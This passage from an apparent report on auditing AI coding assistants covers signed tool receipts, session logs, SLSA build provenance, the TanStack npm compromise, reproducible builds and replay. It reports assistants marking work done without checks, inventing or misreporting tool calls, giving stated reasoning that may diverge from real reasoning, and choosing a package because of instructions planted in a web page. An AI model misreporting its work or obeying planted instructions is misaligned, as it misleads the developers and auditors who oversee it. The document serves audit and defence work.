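A receipt can also list evidence for the decision and name the organisation that supplied it. Farley warns that the signer controls everything inside the receipt, including that name. The evidence counts as independent only if the other organisation signed it with its own key, the auditor got the matching public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the receipt's signer does not control that key. Likewise, an auditor has only one company's word for any log if that company runs the harness, signs the log and certifies that it is complete.

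Receipts can also be used to check the assistant's summary. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the program that runs the tools issues exactly one receipt per call and compares the receipts with the model's claims. The program can then detect calls the model invented, which have no receipt, calls the model left out, and misreported results, such as a claim of five search results when the tool returned three. It can check only the calls that go through it.

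*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead has the service that receives a request attest to it. A package registry could, for instance, sign a statement that it delivered package A at a certain time. The assistant's owner could not forge this statement without the registry's key. Local edits and test runs involve no outside service that could sign for them, so this approach covers only part of a coding session.

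Birkholz and colleagues propose signing the record of a whole conversation instead of each call. The recording tool signs when the session ends or at fixed checkpoints. Nobody can detect changes made before the signing, and the timestamps are the signer's own claims. A signer could also disown a record later by claiming that somebody stole the key. To rule this out, an independent service has to record when it received the signed file. The format includes line-by-line attribution much like Cursor's, but as of February Birkholz and colleagues had not tested that part on real sessions.

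This format and Farley's are both Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A draft expires after six months unless somebody updates it, and it may never become a standard. Birkholz and colleagues revised theirs on 31 August 2026. Another draft would put the same session record into vCon, a general container for conversations, and reuse vCon's rules on signing, redaction and the legal basis for keeping data.

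### What 45 real sessions showed

In *Soei* (2026), Mohammed Nayeem Khan and Sarun Kumar K S of Intel examined how well an assistant's claims match its logs in everyday use. They analysed all 45 sessions with the Copilot agent in VS Code available on Khan's workstation from 23 April to 5 October 2026. The logs held 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions. Khan and K S divided the logs into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of these episodes changed code.

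An episode counted as unverified if the assistant ran no check after its last successful code edit. Checks included compiling the code, running tests, running the changed script and opening the page in a browser. A set of rules sorted the assistant's actions, and Khan judged the rules by reading random samples of 30 episodes. The first version of the rules labelled 42.1% of the code-changing episodes unverified, but it was wrong about 10 of the 30 in the sample. For example, it had not counted builds, or small scripts the assistant had written to test its own work, as checks.

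The fourth and final version labelled 224 episodes, or 25.1%, unverified. In the samples, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were right. Khan and K S used these rates to correct the result:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes the rules correctly called unverified, and the second is the share they wrongly called verified. The corrected estimate is therefore 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide because the samples were small. It reflects only uncertainty about the rules, not how much other developers or assistants might differ.

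The assistant also kept a to-do list. Of 322 items that it marked as completed after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the completion mark. The assistant may have checked some of these later, if it marked several items as completed and then tested everything together. Khan and K S did not correct the 57.8% figure for errors in the rules. Of the 3,697 checks that the assistant ran, only 166 (4.5%) were formal tests. It much more often ran the changed program to see whether it worked.

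The rules could overstate or understate how much had been verified. They recorded that a check had run but not whether it had passed, so a failed test could count as proof. They also missed any check Khan did by hand outside the session.

Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%), spread over 30 episodes, never succeeded. A log that treats every request as a completed edit would record 40 changes that did not happen. Their system, Soei, marks a request as proposed and waits for the tool's result before showing the edit as applied.

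The work behind one change could also span several sessions. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had been the last to change, after a median gap of 8.8 days. A search for sessions that started within ten minutes of another session's end found only 6 of these pairs. An auditor who asks for "the session" behind the CSV import may therefore need two or three, and the dates may not show which ones. Nineteen of the sessions lasted more than 24 hours, so a tool that loads only the last day of history would miss part of them.

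Soei stores the events in a hash-chained ledger. It reduced 76.1 MB of raw logs to a 15.2 MB ledger of 42,398 events, and checking the whole chain took 0.34 seconds on a single laptop core. When Khan and K S altered the status of one event in the middle of the chain, Soei detected the change, but this is the kind of tampering that a hash chain detects best. Soei builds the ledger from the editor's own log files, so the ledger would preserve any changes somebody had already made to those files.

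The ledger is small partly because it leaves out prompts, commands, code and tool output. The prototype also identifies files by their location rather than by a hash of their contents, so an auditor could see that a check followed an edit but could not confirm which version of the file the check covered.

The sample is too narrow to show how often assistants in general skip their checks. All 45 sessions came from one developer using one product, although several models ran in it. Much of the work was testing manufactured computer chips, and the rest included web portals and data tools. Khan did the original work, helped write the rules and judged the samples. Nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same logs because they contain secrets. Khan and K S call the study a pilot. AgentLens, another 2026 study they mention, found blind retries, missing checks or repeated setbacks in 10.7% of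 an assistant's successful benchmark runs. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest the problem is not limited to one workstation.

The CSV import is unverified under the rule in *Soei* because the edit at event 4 came after the test run at event 3. An auditor who compared the closing report only with the test output would miss this, because the two agree. A passing test run on the final code would change the label to "verified", which means that a check followed the last edit, not that the code is correct.

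### Secrets in the log

Full logs are the most useful to auditors, but also to thieves, because they can contain credentials. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts, while 654 were the assistant's messages and 628 were its instructions to tools, so the assistant often repeated secrets it had come across. Some of the matches may be harmless, but 208 closely fitted the formats of real access tokens, and these included five different tokens. Khan and K S say the owners must replace the affected credentials before anyone shares the logs more widely.

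Session logs can expose more than passwords. Birkholz and colleagues note that prompts and tool results can contain personal data and business secrets, and that even a list of software versions can help an attacker. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which would satisfy most of the security and AI rules they reviewed but conflicts with the privacy principle of deleting personal data promptly. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) calls for access controls and for limits on what logs collect and how long they are kept.

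The simplest precaution is to leave sensitive content out. Khan and K S found no credential-like strings in their ledger, as expected, since it stores no messages or commands. Farley also forbids prompts and tool arguments in receipts, but the same draft permits an optional preview of the first 256 characters of a tool's input or output, which could easily include a password. When this content is left out, an auditor might learn that the assistant used the command line 40 times but not which commands it ran.

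Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content but encrypt it separately from the hash chain, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys, decrypt the events and check them against the chain. The arrangement depends on cooperation, because a court order for the key to a whole batch would open every event in it. If the encrypted files disappear, the remaining hashes show that records existed but not what they contained.

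Someone also has to remove secrets from a log before signing or publishing it. Blacking out a password in a signed file invalidates the signature. Santos's system puts the content of each code change on a public file network, where it may remain permanently. The prototype did not scan for secrets before publication, so Santos says any real use would require adding that step.

For a change like the CSV import, a sensible compromise would be to keep commands, exit codes and file hashes readable after removing secrets, and to encrypt the prompts and full output. Reviewers could still see that the last edit came after the tests, but not all of them would have access to the whole conversation.

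### Visible reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the harness saves this text, an auditor can read the model's stated reasons for its choices, such as why it chose package A. Birkholz and colleagues include this text in their format, but they warn that a model's visible reasoning "might diverge from the reasoning that actually produced its actions". They do not estimate how often this happens.

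Some assistants do not show their reasoning at all. Birkholz and Heldt found that Codex stored its reasoning encrypted, so an auditor could read it only with the provider's help. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

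Signing the log does not make the model's explanation any more reliable than its claim that all tests pass, because the model wrote both.

For some changes, the log contains better evidence of why they were made. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that repeatedly tests a program and asks a model to fix the failures. The system links each piece of code that changes to the failed test that preceded the change. It takes the error message directly from the test tool and stores the model's explanation in a separate table. Across 30 small programming tasks, an average of 30% of the pieces of code had such a link. An auditor can run the failed test on the old and new versions to see whether the change fixed it. But the system links everything that changed in one round to the same failure, so an unrelated edit would appear to have the same cause.

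No failed test led to the choice of package A. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it chose the package because the project already used it. The auditor can check this against the project's list of packages from before the session. If package A is missing from the list, the stated reason is false. If it is there, the reason is plausible, but something else may still have determined the choice. Either way, the tool results just before the install command are worth reading, because they would include any web page with instructions to use that package.

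## What does a signed build receipt prove?

A build receipt, which the standards call build provenance, covers the build that produced the file customers installed. Even a complete session log for the CSV import would not cover that build, because it ran after the session ended.

### A receipt for the CSV service

Suppose the team releases version 1.8.0 of its web service through a hosted build service, which runs a list of steps called a workflow. The table shows a shortened receipt with invented values, in the format that SLSA recommends.

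| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | csv-service-1.8.0.tar.gz, SHA-256 5e1f… | The artifact and its hash |
| Build type | Hosted workflow, version 1 | The template for reading the parameters |
| External parameters | Repository example/csv-service, branch main, workflow release.yml | What the person or program that started the build asked for |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit 9c41… of that repository | What the build fetched |
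| Builder | The build service's identifier | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the receipt |
| Run details (optional) | Run 7302, 14:02 to 14:06 | Where to find the build's own logs |

An auditor who hashes the downloaded package and gets 5e1f… knows that the receipt is about that exact file. The receipt identifies the source by the hash of the commit that the build used, because a branch name such as "main" refers to a different commit every time the team merges something. The format lists the commit hash among the resolved dependencies, with anything else the build downloaded.

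That list is not fully reliable. Even at the highest level, SLSA requires only a best effort to complete it, so package A and the four packages that came with it may be missing. (A full list of components belongs in a bill of materials.) At Build Level 2, SLSA also allows the project's own build steps to fill in the list, so the commit hash, which an auditor most wants to rely on, could come from code that the project controls instead of from the build service.

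The external parameters need checking too, since whoever starts a build may be able to set them. In one of SLSA's examples, a workflow accepts compiler settings from the person who runs it, and an attacker uses a setting to insert malicious behaviour without changing the source code.

### How the statement is wrapped and signed

The outer structure comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The predicate is the claim about the subject, which here is every row of the table after the first. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, so a program can distinguish a build receipt from a vulnerability scan of the same file.

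Programs match subjects only by hash, and the file name is optional, so renaming the package makes no difference. A subject can list several hashes made with different methods, and one match is enough. Attackers can construct two files with the same hash under the older MD5 method. If a statement contains both a SHA-256 hash and an MD5 hash, a consumer who accepts either is therefore only as safe as MD5 allows.

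The signer then puts the statement into an envelope with three fields: the statement itself (the payload), its type and one or more signatures. *Package dsse*, a software library for these envelopes, documents exactly which bytes the signature covers. For the CSV service they would look like this:

DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 912 {the statement}

The numbers are the lengths, in bytes, of the type and the statement. The signature covers the type and both lengths, so shifting the boundary between the two parts, or passing the statement off as another type of document, invalidates the signature.

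### Sigstore's short-lived keys

A team could sign its receipts with a key that it keeps for years, but it would have to guard that key from thieves and from any assistant working on the same machine. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing project, avoids the need to guard a key for years by creating a new one for every signature.

1. The build service issues a signed identity token, a short digital pass with information about the workflow that is running.
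2. A signing program creates a private and a public key in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the receipt and discards the private key.
5. The hash, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log to which Sigstore only ever adds entries.

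An auditor can still check the receipt six months later, long after the certificate has expired, because the entry in Rekor is evidence that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The signature shows that the signer held a token for the workflow release.yml at that time, but not which code inside the workflow used it. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that if somebody compromises an identity, or the service that vouches for it, Fulcio might issue certificates to the wrong party. Under the rules in Debian's *security-model.md*, Fulcio must publish every certificate in a public log, and clients must reject any certificate missing from it. A project can therefore discover a certificate that somebody else obtained in its name, but only if it watches the log and can tell the false entry from its own releases.

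### Checking a log with a million entries

A public transparency log uses a tree of hashes to let people confirm that it contains a receipt without downloading the whole log. For example, a log with eight entries has hashes h1 to h8. The log combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash is left, called the root. The log's operator signs the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies just three other hashes: h4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor calculates h3 from the receipt's own entry and works upwards:

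h34 = H(h3 || h4)

h1234 = H(h12 || h34)

root = H(h1234 || h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. A false entry would produce a different root, and finding substitute hashes that produce the signed root would require breaking the hash function. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

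The operator could still fork the log. To detect a fork, independent observers have to compare the roots they receive and check that each new root extends the previous one. A malicious release can also have a valid proof that it is in the log.

### What a consumer checks, in order

Before checking any receipts, a consumer has to decide which builders to trust. SLSA suggests a list that pairs each builder and its signing identity with the highest level at which the consumer trusts it. With Sigstore, the consumer also needs authentic copies of Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. The checks then run in this order:

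1. Verify the signature on the envelope. With Sigstore, this includes the certificate and the log entry.
2. Hash the artifact and compare the result with the subject.
3. Confirm that the predicate type is that of a build receipt.
4. Look up the builder and its signing identity in the list to find the build level.
5. Compare the builder, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values expected for this package. Reject any external parameter that nobody expected.
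6. Optionally, repeat the process for the dependencies.

Somebody has to supply the expected values in step 5. The producer can publish them, the source repository can define them, or the consumer can trust the first release and compare later ones with it. The last method is convenient, but a consumer who starts with a malicious release will treat its values as normal.

The auditor of the CSV import also has to check that commit 9c41… is the one the reviewer approved. SLSA's list of expected values includes the repository but no particular commit, because each release normally comes from a new commit. Without this check, the auditor could accept a valid receipt for a release built from the right repository an hour before the review.

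A registry can run these checks when somebody uploads a package, a consumer can run them before installing it, and an independent monitoring service can run them continuously. SLSA recommends checks at upload wherever possible, since they protect every user of the registry. Checks at upload do not help if an intruder later tampers with the registry. To detect that, somebody outside the registry has to run the checks, such as the consumer or the monitoring service.

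### Build Levels 1 to 3

A receipt is only as reliable as the system that made it. SLSA's three build levels differ mainly in whom the consumer has to trust.

| Level | Main requirement | Whom the consumer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A receipt exists, though it may be unsigned and incomplete | Anyone who could have written or edited the receipt |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the receipt | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
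| Build Level 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build steps | The platform and the people who run it |

A SLSA Level 1 receipt helps with mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the main repository, but SLSA calls such a receipt "trivial to bypass or forge".

Level 2 adds protection against changes after the build, because altering the package or the receipt makes a check fail. It also defends against dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers a package under the name of somebody else's internal package, because the attacker cannot produce a receipt from the real source repository. But SLSA does not require a Level 2 platform to separate builds from one another. It requires some control against tampering with the receipt, but sets no minimum strength for that control.

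At Level 3, no build may alter another build that runs at the same time or later, put false entries into a cache that another build uses, or reach the platform's signing key. The platform itself must generate or verify every field in the receipt except the artifact's name and hash, which the build steps may supply. According to SLSA, this exception is harmless because if a malicious build claims the hash of someone else's artifact, its receipt still names its own source repository, and the consumer will reject it.

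Level 3 still does not protect against a dishonest platform administrator. It also covers only one build, so the CSV service could reach Level 3 even if package A has no receipt. The working draft of SLSA's next version has a separate track for dependencies.

The receipt format has no field for the SLSA level. The consumer works out the level from the builder's identity, and two consumers can reach different answers. SLSA's sample list includes a builder that claims Level 3 but that the consumer trusts only at Level 2.

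### When the assistant builds the release itself

If a coding assistant runs the build command on the developer's laptop and uploads the result, the release cannot get past Level 1, because Level 2 requires every build step to run on a hosted platform, not an individual's workstation. The assistant could write a receipt in the correct format and sign it with a key on the laptop, but the signature would show only that something on that laptop had access to the key. The assistant could also have edited a file after the commit, or built with an altered copy of package A left over from an earlier attempt, and the commit hash in the receipt would be the same.

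For test builds, this is acceptable, and SLSA recommends no guarantees for software built and run on the same machine. For a release, the assistant should push its commit and leave the build to a hosted service that takes the source from the repository. This keeps leftover local files out of the build, and the receipt comes from a system the assistant does not run.

Some teams have a hosted service coordinate the build but run it on their own machine. SLSA applies its requirements to whichever systems supply information for the receipt. The team's machine has to meet all of them if it generates the receipt, but none if the hosted service generates the receipt without its help. A consumer who sees only the hosted service's name may therefore not realise that the build ran on a computer where an assistant also had an account.

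### What the Source Track adds

A build receipt starts from a commit and doesn't record how that commit was made. The Source Track in SLSA 1.2 covers part of this earlier history, in four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires the system that hosts the repository to preserve the history and issue a record of each revision as it happens, showing who made the change, when, and which controls were in force. Level 3 requires the system to continuously enforce the team's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

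These records are much better evidence of identity than Git's author field, which anyone can fill in. If one developer pushes a commit under a colleague's name, the hosting system still records the account that pushed it. If an assistant uses a developer's account, the system will correctly record the developer's login, but the record won't show that an assistant was involved.

The choice of account can also affect how many people review the code. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If the assistant submits the CSV import from its own account, approval by the developer who requested it counts as one review, and Level 4 requires another person to review it too. If the assistant submits it from the developer's account, the developer counts as the first person and a colleague as the second, so the colleague may be the only human who reads the code.

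SLSA describes a related danger, in which somebody who controls both a bot and a personal account uses one to approve the other's work. It suggests barring bots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews. However, it also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This exemption suits a program that only updates version numbers, but not a coding assistant, because one developer's prompt can determine what the assistant writes even if nobody touches its code.

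A Level 4 record shows that two people agreed to the final version of a change. SLSA says that it does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them. It also leaves the format of the detailed records to each hosting system, so an auditor may learn more about a review on one system than on another.

SLSA suggests squashing each reviewed change to keep unreviewed commits out of the main branch. This optional control is sound security advice, but it interferes with current attribution methods because it breaks the link to trace records and can erase AI trailers.

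By default, neither track records the prompt, the model or the session. A build platform can add fields for them to a receipt, although standard checking tools must ignore fields they do not recognise. From Source Level 3, a team can also enforce its own rule, such as "every merge has a saved session log", and have the hosting system record that the rule was in force. SLSA lets the team define what such a rule means, so an outsider would have to ask what counts as a saved log.

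### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack packages with valid build receipts. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, which developers download from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions appeared within six minutes. According to SLSA's account, the attackers exploited three weaknesses in turn.

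The first was a workflow called bundle-size.yml, which ran whenever somebody proposed a change through a pull request. Its trigger, pull_request_target, gives a workflow the main project's security privileges even if the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. The workflow also ran code from the pull request, so an attacker could run code inside TanStack's trusted environment just by opening one, without anyone approving or merging it.

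That code then poisoned the cache of downloaded packages that TanStack's workflows kept to save time. GitHub Actions, the build service, shared this cache between workflows with different triggers. The attacker put altered contents into it under the key that the release workflow, release.yml, would later look up.

When release.yml next ran, it restored the poisoned store and ran the attacker's code. The workflow had permission to request identity tokens. The malicious code took a token from the memory of the program running the build and used it to publish packages directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for publishing. It used the same token to obtain Sigstore certificates and sign receipts. Sigstore's short-lived keys did not prevent this, because the attacker's code was running in the workflow while the token was valid.

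According to the GitHub advisory in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), two malicious versions of each of the 42 packages were published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing one ran a hidden script that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. The script also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. SLSA says the malware spread to more than 170 packages. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the incident reached the company's GitHub environment but not customers' production systems.

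A consumer who followed the usual checks would have found nothing wrong. The signatures were valid and the hashes matched. The receipts correctly listed the expected builder, the repository TanStack/router and the workflow release.yml on the main branch, because the packages had come out of that workflow.

Both runs that published malware failed, which the receipts did not show. They failed because the workflow's own test step found a problem after the packages had been published. SLSA says an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard tools for verifying receipts do not check whether the run succeeded.

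### Would Level 3 have stopped it?

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 receipts, which would have been a serious failure of SLSA's highest build level. SLSA replied that npm's built-in receipts reach only Level 2, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this route.

SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its own levels, but the specification supports its reply. Level 3 prohibits cache poisoning by name. It also prohibits builds from reaching the platform's signing secrets and from influencing later builds, and the TanStack attack did both.

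Still, the reply is true almost by definition. A platform that lets one build poison another's cache does not meet Level 3, so no successful attack of this kind could count against Level 3. Consumers need to know whether a platform that claims the level really provides the isolation, and SLSA allows operators to assess themselves. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA notes that this moves the consumer's trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. That person would also have to keep the workflow away from any cache that outsiders' code can write to.

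Calculating the cache key from all the inputs is a common precaution that prevents a build with different inputs from picking up the wrong entry, but it would not have stopped an attacker who could write altered contents under the correct key. SLSA's specification describes this case and addresses it by letting only the trusted part of the platform write to the cache, or by requiring a Level 3 receipt for every cache entry.

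If the malicious code had reached the release build by some other route, Level 3 would have prevented it from taking the signing identity and making its own receipts. The code could still have altered the package during the build, and the platform would then have signed an accurate receipt for a malicious file. Level 3 also does not stop an attacker who steals a publishing password or token elsewhere from uploading a package with no receipt. Only consumers or registries that require receipts would refuse that package.

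A consumer who required Level 3 and correctly rated npm's receipts at Level 2 would have rejected the malicious TanStack packages, but also every genuine TanStack release.

The Source Track would probably not have helped either. The attackers did not change the release workflow or need permission to write to TanStack's repository. The receipts pointed to the project's real source, and two careful reviewers could have approved every line. Somebody had to examine the published packages, or compare them with an independent build from the same commit, to find the malware.

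The CSV import carries the opposite risk, because any mistake the assistant made is in the source. The commit lists package A, so an isolated platform will install it even if it is malicious. If the copied parser has a security flaw, the platform will build the flaw into the release. A Level 3 receipt would be accurate in both cases. Once someone discovers the problem, the team can use its receipts to find the releases built from commit 9c41… and withdraw them.

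## Can the work be checked by doing it again?

An auditor who does not want to rely on records alone can repeat some of the work and compare the results. For the CSV service, the auditor could rebuild version 1.8.0 from commit 9c41…, replay the assistant's saved session with the model's stored replies, or have a model write the code again from the original request. A rebuild gives the clearest answer if the team has prepared for it.

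### Rebuilding the release

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy of the artifact. Under the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, the software's authors or distributors decide which details of the environment matter, such as build settings and dependency versions.

Suppose a university and a customer each rebuild the release on their own machines and compare the hashes.

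| Builder | File times stored in the archive | Hash of csv-service-1.8.0.tar.gz |
|---|---|---|
| The team's build service | Time of the commit | 5e1f… |
| University | Time of the commit | 5e1f… |
| Customer | Time of the rebuild | a83c… |

The university's matching rebuild is strong evidence that commit 9c41… produces the released file in the recorded environment. An attacker who tampered with the team's build would have had to tamper with the university's in the same way. According to SLSA, a clean rebuild of a reproducible package would not match the output of a poisoned build like TanStack's.

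The customer's mismatch shows only that something differed. The customer can then compare both archives with diffoscope, a program that unpacks files and lists their differences, which in this case would be only dates.

Dates are a very common cause of mismatches. Archives also store each file's owner and permissions, and usually list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* recommends sorting the files by name, setting the owner to zero and giving every file the same fixed time. Random numbers, steps that run in parallel and code tuned to the build machine's processor can also change the result.

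Unpinned inputs, which are files that a build fetches without fixing their exact version, are harder to deal with. According to Reproducible Builds' report for May 2026, a rebuild service for Arch Linux listed the search tool grep as reproducible, but another person's rebuild did not match. The build downloaded translations from a remote site, so the result depended on when it ran. The CSV service would have the same problem if its build accepted any recent version of package A.

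### How often rebuilds match

Debian, a large Linux distribution, comes close to full reproducibility. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports that in May, 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs were reproducible, as were 98.3% of packages that run on any processor. The service behind these figures rebuilds each package Debian distributes, using a build environment recreated from a file saved during the original build, and compares the result with Debian's bit for bit.

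An older test builds each package twice, deliberately varying the environment. An undated results page from Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of packages in the same release as reproducible on 64-bit PCs. This test is good at finding fragile builds, but it cannot reveal a compromised build system because it never compares its builds with the file that users install. Debian now relies on the newer service. Under Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), the next release may not include new packages that can't be reproduced or updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions.

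The largest historical study covers Nixpkgs, the package collection for the Nix package manager. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots dated 2017 to 2023 and compared them with the files Nix had published at the time. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% matched, depending on the snapshot. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the mismatched packages they analysed. An automatic search for four common causes accounted for only about a fifth of the mismatches, leaving the rest to be examined by hand. In one snapshot, a single change to pip, Python's package installer, cut the share of reproducible Python packages to 6%.

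Most software does not get this much care. Dietrich and colleagues' *No Snake Oil*, summarised in Reproducible Builds' July 2026 report, examined 12,180 popular releases from Python's package registry. Two rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers could accept many more by ignoring differences that do not affect how a package works, but an auditor then has to trust the program that decides which differences are harmless. Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps*, covered in Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report, found even lower rates for container images. Only 56% of the 2,000 GitHub projects it studied produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the build set-up.

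A reproducible build can also stop being reproducible over time. The July report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app store F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% of the total passed again. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. A team that wants an auditor to rebuild the CSV service in six months should therefore keep copies of package A and everything else the build downloads.

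Several unrelated parties need to rebuild the software, because a single rebuilder would just be another builder that users have to trust. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which volunteers' computers sign the hash of each Nix build recipe together with the hashes of its results. A server collects these statements so that people can compare them, and it has received more than 150,000. Everyone still depends on that one server. Most package managers also cannot check that independent builders agree before installing a file, so for now the comparison mainly helps specialists.

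### A compiler that hides its own back door

Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's build environment, including its compiler, from Nix's own store. This is a sensible way to measure reproducibility, but a malicious compiler in the store could put the same malware into both builds, and the hashes would match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to hide such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a program the machine can run, and many compilers translate their own source. The attack has four steps:

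1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and inserts a back door into it, such as a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

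The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the back door into every new login program and passes the attack on to every new version of itself. Nobody can find the back door by reading the source, and independent builders will not find it either if they all start from the same compiler.

David A. Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let s be the clean source, A the suspect compiler, which supposedly compiled itself from s, and T an unrelated compiler. X(s) means the program that compiler X produces from s. The auditor first checks that A(s) is identical to A, which shows that the compiler can reproduce itself. An infected compiler passes this check too. The auditor then calculates:

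B1 = T(s)

B2 = B1(s)

B1 and A will contain different instructions because different compilers translated them. But if A is clean, both are translations of the same source, so they should produce identical output when they compile s, and B2 should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's attack, B2 will lack the hidden code and the two files will differ.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

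- T does not contain the same attack, or any other that affects how it compiles s. It may have unrelated faults.
- T can compile s correctly, so s must not rely on features or quirks that only A supports.
- The compiler built from s always gives the same output for the same input.
- The auditor has the exact source and settings that produced A. If another compiler produced A, the auditor needs that compiler's source as well and has to build it with T first.
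- The computer that runs the test and compares the files is not itself compromised.

A mismatch can mean an attack or just a failed assumption, for example because a date is embedded in the compiler. A match shows that A corresponds to s, but s could still contain a back door in plain view.

Finding a suitable T takes some work. The February report mentions a thesis by Laurent Huberdeau, who built a C compiler called pnut that can start from readable source files and any standard Unix shell. If an auditor repeated the test with several shells, an attacker would have to compromise all of them to escape detection.

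### Harmful source that reproduces perfectly

If the parser that the assistant copied into the CSV service has a security flaw, everyone who rebuilds the release correctly will get the same flaw and the same hash. As Levsen says in his slides, insecure software remains insecure when somebody builds it reproducibly.

The 2024 back door in xz, a widely used compression tool, shows that the choice of source matters too. The attacker, who had become one of the project's maintainers, hid malicious code in test files and put the script that activated it only in the release archives. Rebuilding from one of those archives would reproduce the back door, but the public repository lacked the activating script, so comparing the two rebuilds could have exposed the attack. Under the definition of a reproducible build, either can serve as the source.

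Auditors therefore need to match release archives to commits, which can be difficult. *VCAligner*, another study in the July report, examined 2,984 Python packages and found that the usual method of following version labels seemed to work for 85% of them. For the other 15%, auditors would have had to search more than 10 million commits. The study's method of comparing file contents reduced that number to under 65,000.

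A rebuild can confirm that a particular source produced the release, but it doesn't show why anyone wrote that source. If the assistant chose package A because of instructions planted in a web page, the evidence is in the session.

### Replaying the session

In a replay, a program reruns the session but takes the model's replies from the log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), for example, describes a system that stores each reply under a hash of the complete request that led to it.

 

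If the program sends an identical request, it gets the stored reply without a new call to the model. Repeating an identical tool call also returns the stored result.

For the CSV import, the auditor would start from the project's files as they were before the session, apply the recorded edits in order and compare the result with the files in commit 9c41…. A match shows that the recorded edits can produce the final code. A mismatch means the log is missing an edit or contains a false one, somebody changed a file by hand, or the replay program works differently from the original harness. But a forged log can also replay perfectly, because the replay takes the model's replies from the log.

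A replay can also repeat old mistakes. If it reuses the stored result of the CSV test run, the tests will "pass" again even though the assistant has since edited the code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the user choose which steps come from the record and which run live. An auditor could keep the model's replies fixed and run the tests live on the final code. On six recorded failures, full replays gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling a model. However, the benchmark only simulated the model's part, so it is weak evidence about long sessions with real assistants.

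Live steps can lead the program to make a request that is not in the log, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for unmatched requests. An auditor should also ask what "replay" means in a given product. In *NovaFabric* (2026), the "forensic" mode only displays the record, while the "mocked" mode runs the original command again with stored replies.

### Asking the model again

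Giving a model the original request again starts a new session, which may go differently because models normally pick each token, a small piece of text, at random from the likely candidates. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a new run from the same starting point as the same process with a fresh random draw.

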